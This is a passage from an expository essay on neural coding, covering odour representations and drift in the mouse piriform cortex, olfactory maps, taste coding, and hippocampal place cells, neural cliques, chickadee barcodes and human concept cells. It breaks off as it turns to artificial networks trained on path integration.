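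Random wiring can preserve the relations between odours. In a simple model with ten glomeruli and thousands of cortical neurons, each neuron receives input from two glomeruli picked at random and fires only if both are active. Odour A activates glomeruli 1 to 4, odour B activates 3 to 6, and odour C activates 7 to 10. A neuron responds to A if both its inputs lie among glomeruli 1 to 4, which is true of 6 of the 45 possible pairs. B also activates one of those six pairs, 3 and 4, and C activates none. Different neurons will respond to A in different animals, but in each animal about a sixth of them will also respond to B and none will respond to C.

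In *Structure and flexibility in cortical representations of odor space*, Pashkovski, Iurilli and colleagues (2020) tested whether real mice share such relations. They imaged piriform neurons in awake mice while presenting three sets of 22 odorants. The first set was chemically diverse, the second contained six families of closely related odorants, and the third consisted of ketones, esters, aldehydes and acids with progressively longer carbon chains.

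In the diverse set, chemistry only weakly predicted how similar the neural responses were, but odours from the same chemical family evoked similar patterns. The relations between odour responses were also similar across mice. Pashkovski and colleagues could identify an odour left out of one mouse's data by using the distances between odour responses in another mouse. The mice therefore shared a representational geometry, although the responding cells showed no spatial order.

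The cortex also changed the geometry of the odor responses it received from the bulb. Pashkovski and colleagues imaged axon endings from the bulb and found that their responses to most odorants were organized by carbon chain length. Responses in layer 3 of the piriform cortex, which receives much of its input from other piriform neurons, were organized mainly by chemical group. A linear classifier identified individual odorants better from the bulb's axons than from the cortex, but the cortex carried more information about which odorants were related.

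To test which odours smell alike to mice, the researchers let them get used to one odour and then measured their response to another. The mice's behaviour matched the geometry of odour responses in layer 3 better than the geometry of those in the bulb. This correlation doesn't show that mice use these cortical patterns to judge similarity.

Two further experiments traced the change to connections within the cortex. When Pashkovski and colleagues used a toxin to stop piriform neurons from signalling to one another, the relations between odours became more like those in the bulb. They also repeatedly exposed mice to a mixture of aldehydes and ketones, which made the patterns for those two groups more alike. Random inputs can account for many of the relations that mice share, but a mouse's experience also shapes how its cortex relates odours.

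The inputs to the piriform cortex may not be entirely random. One public review of *Adult-neurogenesis allows for representational stability and flexibility in early olfactory system* cites evidence that individual mitral cells project in an organised way along the cortex's front-to-back axis. This would be a bias in the wiring rather than a map of odours, but it means the random model is only an approximation.

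### Words, pictures and places

Kehl and colleagues recently became the first to record odour responses from single neurons in the human piriform cortex, in 17 epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes. According to The Transmitter, the participants sniffed 15 odours, including garlic, banana, fish and turpentine, while the researchers recorded from the piriform cortex, amygdala, hippocampus and entorhinal cortex, a region connected to the hippocampus. The researchers could identify the odour from activity in any of the four areas, most reliably from the piriform cortex.

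Some piriform neurons also responded to pictures and words. One responded to the smell of black liquorice, its written name, pictures of the sweet, and the similar smell of anise. Franks concluded that such cells encode concepts rather than odours. People who read "liquorice" may instead imagine its smell, reactivating the neurons that normally respond to it. In either case, piriform activity can't simply reflect the activity of receptors in the nose, since a written word contains no odorant.

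Amygdala neurons fired faster for pleasant odours than for unpleasant ones, and hippocampal activity predicted whether participants would name an odour correctly.

Piriform neurons in mice can also acquire responses to things other than odours. In *Acquisition of non-olfactory encoding improves odour discrimination in olfactory cortex*, Federman, Romano and colleagues (2024) trained mice in virtual reality to associate odours with visual scenes for a reward. The neurons at first encoded only odours, but after learning, many odour-responsive neurons also responded to the scene or the mouse's position. Odours also became easier to tell apart using the neurons' activity.

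In *Experience shapes the transformation of olfactory representations along the cortico-hippocampal pathway*, Schiltz, Broux and colleagues (2026) followed odour signals further into the brain by recording more than 1,400 neurons in mice that smelled familiar and new odours. Neurons closer to the hippocampus responded to fewer odorants. Information about an odour's identity was also more separate there from information about its familiarity. Later stages therefore seem to separate signals that the olfactory cortex mixes together.

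### Drift over a month

In representational drift, the set of neurons that respond to an unchanged stimulus gradually changes. Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues looked for this in smell in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (2020). To record from the same piriform neurons for weeks, they cemented fine electrode probes to the skulls of mice. They followed 379 neurons in six mice for 32 days. Every eight days they presented four or eight chemically diverse odorants, seven times each.

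Only 2.8 per cent of the neurons kept stable responses throughout. Within a single day, the sizes of the neurons' responses on some trials explained 94 per cent of the variation in response size on others. This fell to 52 per cent across eight days, 31 per cent across 16, 22 per cent across 24 and 8 per cent across 32. A linear classifier trained on responses from the first 200 milliseconds after a sniff identified 74 per cent of odours correctly on the first day and 33 per cent on the last, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

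About the same share of neurons responded to odours throughout, and a classifier trained and tested on the same day did only slightly worse at the end than at the start. The cortex therefore still carried the information, but in a pattern that a classifier trained earlier could no longer decode.

Schoonover and colleagues also measured how fast the responses drifted. They treated the population's response to an odour as an arrow in a space with one axis per neuron. The angle between an odour's arrows on two days is zero if the pattern is unchanged and 90 degrees if the patterns are unrelated. After allowing for variation between trials, they estimated that the arrow turned about 1.3 degrees a day.

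Experience affected the speed of drift, but emotional importance apparently did not. Neural responses to odours that mice smelled every day drifted by 0.4 degrees a day, compared with 0.9 for unfamiliar odours. When the daily exposure stopped, responses to the familiar odours drifted as fast as the others. Responses to an odour that the researchers had paired with an electric shock drifted by 1.2 degrees a day, about as fast as responses to neutral odours, yet the mice continued to flee from it.

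Two findings suggest that the drift did not come from the probes moving and recording different neurons. Each neuron's spikes kept nearly the same shape, with a median correlation of 0.97 between the first and last days. The stronger evidence is that responses to familiar odours drifted slowly while responses to unfamiliar odours drifted fast, in the same neurons during the same sessions. A moving probe should have affected both equally.

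Changes in behaviour can also look like drift. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* reports that arousal, running and other behaviour alter activity across many brain areas, including areas that do not reliably represent the stimulus. Schoonover and colleagues argue that changes in arousal would make responses vary around a constant average, whereas the piriform responses moved steadily away from where they began. Responses could also change steadily if a mouse grew calmer every week, but this wouldn't easily explain why responses to familiar and unfamiliar odours drifted at different speeds.

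*Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* describes drift outside the piriform cortex, in an area that neuroscientists long considered stable. Schoonover and colleagues suggest that orderly wiring limits drift in vision. A visual neuron that loses one connection will probably gain another carrying signals from nearly the same point in space, whereas a piriform neuron may gain one from an unrelated glomerulus.

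### Where the drift begins

It is unclear whether the piriform cortex creates its own drift or inherits it from the olfactory bulb. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* reports that odour responses in the bulb stayed relatively stable over months, both in single neurons and across whole populations. But *How the olfactory bulb maintains stable odor manifolds* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports drift there, based on a reanalysis of recordings from mice that smelled the same odours repeatedly for seven to nine days. The responses of mitral cells weakened, and the plane containing the vectors for the different odours rotated. The relations between the odours remained largely stable, although the patterns for two very similar mixtures moved apart.

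The two results may differ because of how often the mice smelled the odours. In the model Zheng and colleagues propose, repeated exposure strengthens inhibition in the bulb, so it could cause changes that occasional testing would not. But daily exposure slowed drift in the piriform cortex, so the same experience may have opposite effects in the bulb and the cortex.

Other models can produce cortical drift in different ways. In *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024), connections in the piriform cortex fluctuate at random over days, while learning acts over seconds and stabilises the patterns. In *Adult-neurogenesis allows for representational stability and flexibility in early olfactory system*, drift comes from the new granule cells that a rodent's olfactory bulb gains throughout life, which leave the bulb's overall code stable but make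 the piriform cortex drift. One of its reviewers objected that the simulation appears to replace every granule cell within 11 days, whereas real ones survive for much of the animal's life. The models show that any of several causes would be enough to produce drift, but not which one operates in a mouse.

### How later stages could read a drifting code

Suppose a later neuron distinguishes two odours by comparing the spike counts of two piriform neurons. On the first day, odour A evokes 10 spikes in neuron 1 and 2 in neuron 2, while odour B evokes the reverse. The later neuron signals A when neuron 1 fires more and B when neuron 2 does. A month later, the responses to A and B have swapped. The distance between the two responses is the same, but the later neuron now mistakes each odour for the other.

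A stable geometry is therefore not enough for a reader that never changes, but it would make relearning easier. Once a reader had relearned the pattern for A, it could work out the pattern for B from the unchanged relation between the two. With many odours, it could use a few familiar ones to recover the rest.

Schoonover and colleagues doubt that the brain can do this, because the geometry in their mice drifted too. They calculated how similar the neural responses to each pair of odours were on each day. Over time these similarities changed so much that they matched the earlier ones only slightly better than if the odours' labels had been shuffled. Schaffer (2023) takes the opposite position in *Stable geometry is inevitable in drifting neural representations*.

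The choice of odours may explain much of the disagreement. Schoonover and colleagues used odorants that were very different from one another, and Pashkovski and colleagues had also found only a weak relation between chemistry and cortical activity for such odorants. In the invented example with ten glomeruli, rewiring the cortex at random would preserve the overlap between A and B because they share glomeruli. If no two odours shared glomeruli, there would be little structure to preserve, and most of the measured differences would come from which neurons the probe happened to record. A month-long recording with closely related odorants would be a better test.

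Alternatively, the neurons that read the code may keep learning. A change of about one degree is small enough that a neuron adjusting every day could follow the drift if it received a signal indicating the correct response. That signal might come from the brain replaying earlier activity during rest, or from the olfactory bulb if its output is stable enough.

Schoonover and colleagues favour a related idea, in which the piriform cortex learns quickly and continually overwrites itself. A slower-learning area downstream would store lasting memories, using input from both the piriform cortex and the olfactory bulb. This would explain why daily exposure to an odour slows drift and why the effect disappears once exposure stops, but nobody has identified the slower area.

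The brain may also identify some odours without the piriform cortex. The bulb sends signals directly to several other areas, including parts of the amygdala, and one of these routes could have made the mice flee from the odour they associated with shock. Silencing the piriform cortex weeks after the training would test this. If the mice still fled, then drift there would not prevent them from recognising that odour.

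A stable signal might also exist in neurons that the probes missed. Schoonover and colleagues recorded about 63 neurons per mouse, a tiny sample of the piriform cortex. Training the classifier on several days at once did not make it more accurate on later days, so they found no sign of a stable group among these neurons. A decoder with access to the whole population could do better.

### Whether smell undermines the map

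Barwich, Dietrich and Firestein argue that success in studying vision led neuroscientists to treat the map as the general model of sensory coding. Neighbouring points on the retina send signals to neighbouring points in the visual cortex, and the auditory cortex arranges sound frequencies in a similar way. Researchers then expected to find odours mapped like this too.

Barwich and colleagues give three reasons for thinking that even the olfactory bulb, which looks orderly, is not such a map:

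- **Function:** Colour and pitch vary along a few continuous dimensions, but odorants differ in thousands of ways that no flat sheet could keep in order. A glomerulus doesn't represent one chemical feature, because its receptor doesn't detect just one.
- **Development:** When researchers put one receptor gene in the place of another, the altered neurons formed new glomeruli in unexpected positions. Axons therefore create glomeruli as they come together, and don't grow towards sites that already exist.
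- **Circuitry:** A single glomerulus contains 15 known types of synaptic interaction, so the bulb processes odours actively and does much more than display receptor activity.

The first argument is the strongest, but it rules out only a map of odours, not a map of receptors. Schoonover and colleagues describe the glomeruli as fixed in position, and Zheng and colleagues call their arrangement stereotyped. Signals from a particular glomerulus could therefore identify a particular receptor type to later neurons, even if neighbouring glomeruli had nothing chemical in common. The gene-swapping experiments show how these positions arise during growth, and a map that forms this way can still be reliable in an adult.

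Drift is the fourth part of the argument. In the experiment that Barwich and colleagues cite, daily exposure didn't stop the drift but more than halved its speed, so they understate the effect when they call it minimal.

Another objection to maps is that somebody would have to read them, and nobody believes in a little person inside the head. This objection applies equally to a scattered code, since other neurons must respond appropriately to any pattern, whether or not it forms a map. A map is also useful without a reader, because placing neurons that need to communicate close together keeps their connections short.

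Barwich and colleagues propose instead that the brain follows flexible rules. They point to evidence that sensory neurons in the nose change which genes they use after time in a new environment, and so adjust their sensitivity. In one study of mice, about 45 per cent of the neuron types changed in this way. Barwich and colleagues compare this to satellite navigation, which recalculates a route from current signals. The comparison is unfortunate, because satellite navigation needs a stored map of the roads to find a route.

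The piriform cortex is a counterexample to the claim that every sensory cortex is a map of its stimuli. It doesn't show that maps are unimportant in vision or hearing, and Barwich and colleagues do not claim that all senses work like smell. They also question whether "representation" is a useful idea at all. The results from Pashkovski and colleagues are some evidence against that view, since the relations between odours were similar across mice and matched how the mice perceived them.

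### Whether taste and smell share a scheme

Mammals detect odours, sweetness, bitterness and umami with receptors from the same very large class of proteins, and both smell and taste send their signals to the brain as spikes.

It is less clear whether smell and taste share a coding scheme. Each glomerulus has a fixed label, but the label identifies a receptor type, not an odour, so the brain has to compare many glomeruli. In taste, one label could identify both a type of receptor cell and a quality, such as sweet, because there are so few qualities. Both senses might therefore sort signals by receptor in the periphery and compare them in the brain, differing only in how much comparison they need. This fits the finding that many taste neurons respond to one quality when stimuli are weak and to several when stimuli are strong. If most taste fibres turn out to be true labelled lines, however,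 the two senses use different schemes.

The cortical areas for taste and smell look more alike. In awake mice, taste neurons were scattered, as piriform neurons are, and learning to avoid salt changed which of them responded to it. In people, *Tastes and retronasal odours evoke a shared flavour-specific neural code* reports that tastes and odours reaching the nose from the mouth evoke overlapping patterns in the insula. A classifier for tastes did worse when it was trained and tested on data from different days, though the result was only just significant (*p* = 0.044). The corresponding drop for odours was not significant, which may mean that their patterns are more stable or that the experiment was too small to detect a change. The overlap between tastes and odours could be learned, since people usually experience a food's taste and smell together. Learning could lead two senses with quite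 different codes to activate the same cortical neurons.

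## Whether the hippocampus uses one code for places, sounds and memories

The hippocampus, a curved structure deep in the brain's temporal lobe, receives signals from every sense after other areas have processed them, so it would be a natural place for a common code. Damage to it impairs the formation of new memories. Many of the signals enter through the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, and the main route inside the hippocampus runs through the dentate gyrus, then region CA3, then region CA1.

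### Place cells, grid cells and remapping

A place cell fires when an animal is in one part of its surroundings, known as the cell's place field. *Navigation in Real-World Environments* credits the discovery to O'Keefe and Dostrovsky, who found such cells in CA1 and CA3. Grid cells, in the entorhinal cortex, fire at many places that form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. Some artificial networks trained to navigate develop units with a similar pattern.

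Place cells also carry information in the timing of their spikes. While a rodent moves, the voltage in its hippocampus rises and falls 4 to 10 times a second, a pattern called the theta rhythm. As the animal crosses a cell's place field, the cell fires at an earlier point in each successive theta cycle. *Neural Mechanisms of Self-Location* explains that this point, or phase, encodes how far the animal has travelled through the field, which the firing rate alone does not.

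A place cell signals a particular location only within one environment. When a rat moves to a different room, some of its place cells fall silent, others start firing, and others move their fields to new positions. Neuroscientists call this remapping. Suppose a cell fires by the door in room A and by the window in room B. To distinguish the two locations, a neuron receiving that cell's signals also needs information about which room the rat is in. Interviewed in *Squeak, memory* (Stoddard, 2005), the neuroscientist Howard Eichenbaum compared hippocampal cells to a scratchpad on which the brain can write many memories at different times.

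### Startled mice and neural cliques

Joe Tsien's laboratory at Boston University looked for a code that is the same in every animal despite such changes. Barbieri inferred a universal code from shared tissues and instincts, whereas Tsien's team recorded the neural activity between the two. In *Identification of network-level coding units for real-time representation of episodic experiences* (2005), Lin, Osan and colleagues used a 96-channel array to record as many as 260 CA1 neurons at once in a mouse. According to Stoddard, the previous limit in mice was about 29. The researchers startled the mice with a puff of air on the back, a drop of about a foot inside a box, or a few seconds of violent shaking.

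Each type of event changed the firing of a different combination of neurons. *Subspace Projection Approaches to Classification and Visualization of Neural Network-Level Encoding Patterns* (Oşan, Zhu and colleagues, 2007) describes 250 neurons recorded together during these three events and a loud sound. Just under half didn't respond to any of the events, while 50 responded to one, 39 to two, 23 to three and 23 to all four. The paper's best decoder used directions in the neurons' activity along which different events were far apart relative to the variation between repetitions of the same event. On trials not used in training, it scored 0.96, compared with 0.2 for guessing.

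Lin and colleagues grouped neurons with similar responses into "neural cliques". The members of a clique tended to fire together, so the clique as a whole signalled an event more reliably than any one member, whose response varied from trial to trial. The researchers then wrote 1 for an active clique and 0 for an inactive one. A simplified version with three events and five cliques would look like this:

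| Event | Any startle | Drop or shake | Puff only | Drop only | Shake only | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air puff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10100 |
| Drop | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11010 |
| Shake | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11001 |

A drop has the code 11010 in any mouse that has these cliques, even though the neurons in them differ from mouse to mouse. In their review *Organizing principles of real-time memory encoding*, Lin, Osan and Tsien (2006) called such strings "universal neural codes" and proposed using them to compare brain activity across individuals and species.

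### What the definition of a clique guarantees

Much of this universality comes from how the researchers define a clique. If "drop only" means the neurons that respond to drops and nothing else, then that clique is active during a drop in every animal that has it. The string for a drop must therefore be the same in every animal. Two mice could use very different neurons, connections and spike timing and still produce identical strings.

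Xie, Fox and colleagues (2016), in *Brain Computation Is Organized via Power-of-Two-Based Permutation Logic*, turned the idea into a general theory, also from Tsien's laboratory. For *i* different inputs, they predict

*N* = 2ⁱ − 1

cliques, one for every possible combination of inputs. Four inputs give 15 cliques. They report finding this arrangement for food, fear and social contact, in several brain areas, and in hamsters as well as mice.

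But those 15 categories cover every way a neuron can respond to at least one of four events. Finding neurons in all 15 shows only that no combination is missing, which could happen by chance. In the recording of 250 neurons, there were 289 responses out of a possible 1,000, or about 29 per cent. If every neuron had responded to each event independently with that probability, all 15 categories would probably have contained at least one neuron.

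If neurons had responded to each event independently, about two would have responded to all four (0.289⁴ × 250 ≈ 1.7), but the recording contained 23. The general cliques are therefore not just a product of sorting neurons into categories. Their neurons may detect something common to all startling events, or they may be easily excited by anything. Xie and colleagues also report that dopamine-releasing neurons follow a simpler scheme, so the predicted pattern can fail to appear.

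The size of the categories doesn't seem to be universal, though. In the 2007 recording, 17 per cent of responsive neurons responded to all four events. Oşan, Chen and colleagues pooled 1,623 neurons from seven mice in *Differential Consolidation and Pattern Reverberations within Episodic Cell Assemblies* (2011), and found that the figure was 49 per cent (286 of 583). They note that the percentages may vary between animals depending on where the electrodes lie. The two analyses may also have used different thresholds for a response.

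A binary string also discards information about the strength of an event. In the 2011 experiment, Oşan, Chen and colleagues dropped mice from several heights between 5 and 30 centimetres and varied the length of the air puff. Of the 583 responsive neurons, 299 changed their firing with the strength of the event. The categories also depend on which events the experimenter chooses, much as the clusters of taste neurons depended on the choice of chemicals. Adding a fifth event would raise the number of possible cliques from 15 to 31.

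Sorting neurons by their responses could also miss part of the code. *An emergent neural coactivity code for dynamic memory* reports that CA1 neurons firing within milliseconds of each other distinguished between rules for getting a reward, and that this information was unrelated to what each neuron responded to individually.

Weaker versions of the patterns reappeared spontaneously in the moments after each event, which is some evidence that the patterns matter to the mouse. In the 2011 study, this happened mainly in neurons whose responses didn't depend on the event's strength. Oşan, Chen and colleagues suggest that this is how the hippocampus selects general features for long-term storage. But nobody activated or silenced a clique in these experiments, so the experiments don't show that later stages respond to it as a unit.

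*A universal hippocampal memory code across animals and environments* (2025), a preprint, offers a better test of universality. Rats performed the same conditioning task in several environments while researchers imaged their hippocampal neurons. Place-related activity remapped between environments, but task-related activity stayed stable, and its geometry was similar across rats. This similarity was not guaranteed, because two rats could distinguish all the same events and still have different distances between the activity patterns for those events. However, the similarity may not be specific to the hippocampus. Every rat went through the same sequence of events, and activity that simply followed that sequence would have a similar geometry in any brain area.

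### Navigating through sound

In 2017 Aronov and colleagues tested whether the cells that represent places can also represent sound frequency. A rat held down a lever while a tone rose from 2 to 22 kilohertz, and earned a reward if it let go while the tone was between 15 and 22 kilohertz. The tone rose at different speeds on different trials, so the rat couldn't succeed by timing, and a cell that fired after a fixed delay would fire at a different point in the frequency range each time the speed changed.

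*Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?*, a critical review, reports that 40 per cent of CA1 cells were active at some point in the task, but only 5.5 per cent fired at a particular frequency, compared with 9.4 per cent in the medial entorhinal cortex, where many grid cells are. Together, these frequency-tuned cells covered the tone's whole range, including frequencies well below the target. Many also acted as place cells or grid cells when the rat walked around.

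Most of the cells stopped responding when the rat merely heard the same tones. *The hearing hippocampus* also reports that fewer cells were tuned to frequency when the rat still got a reward but no longer controlled when the sound ended. Fibres of the auditory nerve, by contrast, respond to a tone whether or not the animal has a use for it. The hippocampus seems to represent whatever variable the animal is moving through to reach a goal.

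The review objects that many apparent responses to sounds and smells disappear when experimenters account for the animal's location, which Aronov and colleagues did not do. This concern is reasonable for cells that fire whenever a rat is at the lever, but location is a less convincing explanation for a cell that fires at 8 kilohertz and not at 12, since the rat is at the lever for both, unless its posture changes as the tone rises.

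Another explanation is that the brain treats pitch as a kind of height. *Brain Bases for Navigating Acoustic Features* points out that people implicitly associate higher frequencies with higher positions in space, so the cells might still represent a place. The tone's frequency also indicated how close the rat was to a reward, so the cells could have been tracking progress towards the reward rather than the sound itself. Either explanation still implies a general scheme in which one population of cells represents position along different kinds of scale.

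Researchers have used fMRI to look for the same scheme in people by measuring an indirect sign of grid cells. Because a grid's axes repeat every 60 degrees, the total activity of many aligned grid cells should rise and fall six times as the direction of movement turns full circle. *The hearing hippocampus* lists studies that found this sixfold pattern when people moved through imagined spaces, including one whose two dimensions were smells. The pattern is consistent with grid cells, but fMRI can't detect single cells.

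If this is a universal rule, it describes how the hippocampus organises information, not what a given cell's spikes mean. The same cell can signal a corner of a box in one task and an 8-kilohertz tone in another, so its activity can't be decoded with a fixed lookup table.

### Bats without a steady theta rhythm

Comparisons between species can show whether similar tuning comes from a similar mechanism. One explanation of grid cells, the oscillatory interference model, depends on the theta rhythm. Suppose one oscillation always runs at 8 cycles per second, and a second runs faster by 2 cycles per second for every metre per second that a rat moves east. When the rat moves east at 0.4 metres per second, the second oscillation runs at 8.8 cycles per second. The two come back into step every 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 seconds, during which the rat travels 50 centimetres. At twice the speed, they come into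 step twice as often, so the distance is still 50 centimetres. A neuron that fires when they are in step therefore fires every 50 centimetres eastward at any speed. *Network mechanisms of grid cells* explains that combining several such oscillations, for directions 60 degrees apart, produces a hexagonal grid.

Experiments on rodents seemed to support the model. When two research groups reduced the theta rhythm by inactivating the medial septum, an area that helps generate it, the grids became less regular. But Pilly and Grossberg (2013), in *How reduction of theta rhythm by medial septum inactivation may covary*, argue that inactivating the septum also deprives the entorhinal cortex of acetylcholine, a signalling chemical, and that this loss could have disrupted the grids.

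In 2011 Yartsev and colleagues reported grid cells in Egyptian fruit bats, which don't have a continuous theta rhythm, so not all mammals need one to have grid cells. *Theta Oscillations Gate the Transmission of Reliable Sequences* suggests that the bat's entorhinal cortex may receive stronger inputs, which would keep its activity reliable without theta, whereas rodents need the rhythm. Bats and rodents would then produce the same tuning in different ways.

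The bat result doesn't rule out every version of the interference model. In the example above, the grid spacing depends only on the difference between the two oscillations' frequencies, so the 8 cycles per second cancels out. An irregular rhythm would work equally well if both oscillations sped up and slowed down together. *Advantages and detection of phase coding in the absence of rhythmicity* explores timing codes of this kind. Bats could share the rodents' timing code in a form that is harder to detect, or they could have no timing code. Their place cells and grid cells are good evidence that bats and rodents represent space in a common way, but not that their spikes encode it in the same way.

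### Chickadee barcodes

Black-capped chickadees hide thousands of seeds and return for them later. Selmaan Chettih and colleagues in Aronov's laboratory at Columbia University recorded from the hippocampus while the birds hid and retrieved sunflower seeds in an arena with 128 small covered holes. The Transmitter's *Neural ‘barcodes’ help seed-stashing birds recall their hidden hauls* (2023) reports that the birds had place cells, as rodents do. Each time a bird hid a seed, its hippocampus also produced a brief pattern of activity specific to that event, which the researchers call a barcode. The barcode was unrelated to the place-cell activity at the site, and it reappeared when the bird came back for that seed.

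Two neighbouring holes activate nearly the same place cells, so memories stored only as places would be easy to confuse. This second code would prevent that by giving each seed its own unrelated barcode, keeping the memories distinct however close the holes are.

The experiment doesn't yet show that birds use barcodes to remember. John Sakon, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved, told The Transmitter that the study lacked behavioural evidence, such as a barcode being more likely to reappear before a successful retrieval than before a failed one. Barcodes are also weak evidence that birds and mammals have different codes. Hiding a seed is a distinct event with an exact time and place, and a rat running around a box does nothing comparable. Rats might produce barcodes too if experimenters gave them events as easy to tell apart.

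### Human concept cells

Recordings from electrodes implanted in epilepsy patients have revealed concept cells in the hippocampus and nearby areas. Each cell responds to a particular person or thing in many forms. The most famous responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. A concept cell may fire for both photographs of someone and their written name, much like the neuron in the olfactory cortex that responded to the smell, name and picture of liquorice.

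The neuroscientist Rodrigo Quian Quiroga thinks these cells reveal a basic difference between humans and other animals. The hippocampus is thought to perform pattern separation, turning similar inputs into distinct patterns of activity so that similar memories don't interfere with each other. Theory and experiments support this in several species, but Quian Quiroga's *No Pattern Separation in the Human Hippocampus* (2020) argues from single-neuron recordings that humans lack it. If the same neurons respond to Anna wherever she appears, then two memories that include Anna must share those neurons. On his account, a memory of meeting Anna in a café consists of the Anna cells and the café cells being active together, and neither group changes its response with the context.

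Neuroscience News' *Human Intelligence Just Got Less Mysterious* reports his view that this could explain people's ability to generalise and think creatively. Storing Anna separately for every occasion would make it harder to form a general idea of her.

In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, Rey, Panagiotaropoulos, Quian Quiroga and colleagues (2025) found that context did not change how neurons responded in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus. *Encoding of long-term associations through neural unitization* proposes that a neuron that links several associated items responds equally to all of them, so even memories of different people may overlap. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, 17 patients learned a story made from pictures that had activated their neurons. The neurons' activity during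 sleep reflected the content of the story but not the order of its events.

An example shows why many theorists still think the hippocampus needs separate patterns. Suppose a person remembers three events:

- Anna ate cake at the café.
- Anna ate soup at home.
- Ben ate soup at the café.

If the brain stored these memories only as links between pairs of concepts, it would link Anna to the café, Anna to soup, and soup to the café. Together, these links would produce a memory of Anna eating soup at the café, which never happened. A neuron that responds only to one whole event would prevent this error. People do make such errors, so the example doesn't refute Quian Quiroga, but a memory system that made them constantly would be of little use.

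### Replies to Quian Quiroga

In *On pattern separation in the primate, including human, hippocampus*, Rolls replied that pattern separation is especially important in the dentate gyrus and CA3, so overlapping responses elsewhere would not be enough evidence against it. In *Pattern Separation in the Human Hippocampus*, Suthana, Ekstrom and colleagues (2021) defended both pattern separation and the complementary process of pattern completion, which recovers a whole memory from part of it.

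Others doubt that concept cells represent memories of events. *Two kinds of memory signals in neurons of the human hippocampus* argues that they represent factual knowledge, such as who Anna is, and that the tasks used to study them don't require patients to remember when or where they saw a picture. When patients had to say whether a word had appeared earlier in a list, some hippocampal neurons responded to a particular word only when it was repeated, whereas a concept cell would have responded both times. *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans* reports recordings from 30 people in which some hippocampal neurons responded to a particular combination of elements but not to any one element alone. Neurons of this kind would prevent the mistake about Anna's soup.

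Brain imaging provides evidence from the regions that Rolls considers most important. The fMRI response to a picture falls when the picture is repeated, and *Plasticity of hippocampal memories in humans* describes a study that used this effect. If the brain treated photographs of two different apples as the same thing, the response to the second should fall too. The response recovered in the dentate gyrus and CA3, as though the second apple were new, but not in CA1. *Successful retrieval of competing spatial environments in humans* found that patterns in the hippocampus were more similar when people recalled the same city than when they recalled different ones.

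Showing that two patterns in the hippocampus are distinguishable is easier than showing that the hippocampus separated them. Suppose two memories each activate 100 neurons and share 90 of them. A decoder could still distinguish the memories using the neurons they don't share. Whether this counts as pattern separation depends on the input. If the input patterns shared 95 of their 100 neurons, the hippocampus has separated them slightly, but if they shared 80, it has made them more alike. Similarly, with concept cells, overlap between two patterns in the hippocampus doesn't show that they overlapped less before they reached it. To find out, researchers would have to record the input and output of the hippocampus in the same person.

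### Recordings from 2025 and 2026

In *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus*, Tallman, Steinmetz and Wixted (2025) searched another group's recordings from 55 patients for neurons that respond to individual memories. The patients had studied a set of pictures and then tried to recognise them among new ones. If each old picture activates only a few hippocampal neurons, most responses to old pictures will be weak, but a few will be very strong. The distribution of responses should therefore have a longer upper tail for old pictures than for new ones.

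The 736 hippocampal neurons showed a difference in this direction, but it was not significant (*p* = 0.070). The difference between the hippocampus and the amygdala was only just significant (*p* = 0.049). The result was clearer for pictures that had made a neuron's firing rise from a low level when the patient first studied them (*p* = 0.004). Removing the strongest 0.25 per cent of responses eliminated the effect, as expected if it comes from very few neurons. These results moderately support the idea that individual memories have their own neurons. They don't test pattern separation directly, because the analysis didn't compare similar memories with dissimilar ones.

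Kurilenko, Mosher and colleagues, in *Cellular code for mnemonic pattern separation in the human hippocampus* (preprint, September 2026), recorded 3,506 neurons in 97 patients. Some of the new pictures the patients saw closely resembled old ones, and the patients often mistook them for the originals. In those trials they answered "old", as they did when they correctly recognized an old picture. A neuron that signals the patient's choice should respond the same way in both cases, and some neurons did. Others responded differently to the false match and the real one, even though the patient had failed to tell them apart.

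Together, these hippocampal neurons predicted whether the patient had actually seen the picture before, while neurons in a frontal-lobe area involved in planning movements predicted what the patient would decide. The hippocampus therefore contained information that the patients' answers did not reflect. Kurilenko and colleagues describe these responses as compatible with pattern separation. This caution is appropriate because a neuron that fires in proportion to how familiar a picture seems would also respond a little less to a near match than to the original, even if the two pictures did not have distinct patterns.

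These results weaken the claim that the human hippocampus has no pattern separation, but they don't remove the evidence for concept cells. The human hippocampus could contain both concept cells and neurons that separate patterns, just as the chickadee hippocampus contains both place cells and barcodes.

Quian Quiroga's claim about species is weaker than his claim about concept cells. Tyree, Metke and Miller (2023) found neurons in the marmoset hippocampus that responded selectively to the face or voice of a particular marmoset, and some single neurons represented identity across both. The rats in the 2025 preprint also had task-related activity that stayed the same when the environment changed, so stability across contexts is not uniquely human. The species comparison is also confounded by method, because most evidence for remapping comes from rodents walking around, while most evidence for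 concept cells comes from patients looking at pictures in a hospital. *Successful retrieval of competing spatial environments in humans* notes that measuring remapping usually requires recording more than 40 neurons at once, which researchers can rarely do in people.

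## Artificial networks trained on navigation and smell

The artificial networks that imitated a mouse's taste decisions were trained to reproduce the activity of recorded neurons as well as to choose correctly, so some of their units were bound to resemble neurons. A network trained only on an animal's task is a better test of whether the task produces the code. If its units still come to respond like the animal's neurons, the demands of the task may explain why the animal has such neurons.

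A modeller's other choices, such as the number of units, the form of the output and the penalties on activity, can also shape a network's responses, which makes it difficult to attribute them to the task. If a task causes a certain response, that response should persist when the modeller changes any choice that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. Researchers have argued most about this over grid cells, the entorhinal neurons that fire at places arranged in a regular hexagonal pattern. A network trained to classify odours makes a useful comparison.

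### How a network learns to track its position

Path integration means tracking one's position from one's own movements. A person who walks three metres east and then four metres north in a dark room can work out that the starting point is now five metres away. In general,

position now = starting position + Σ (velocity × time step).

A network has to hold this running total in the activity of its units and update it with every movement. Recurrent networks can do this because activity at one moment affects activity at the next.

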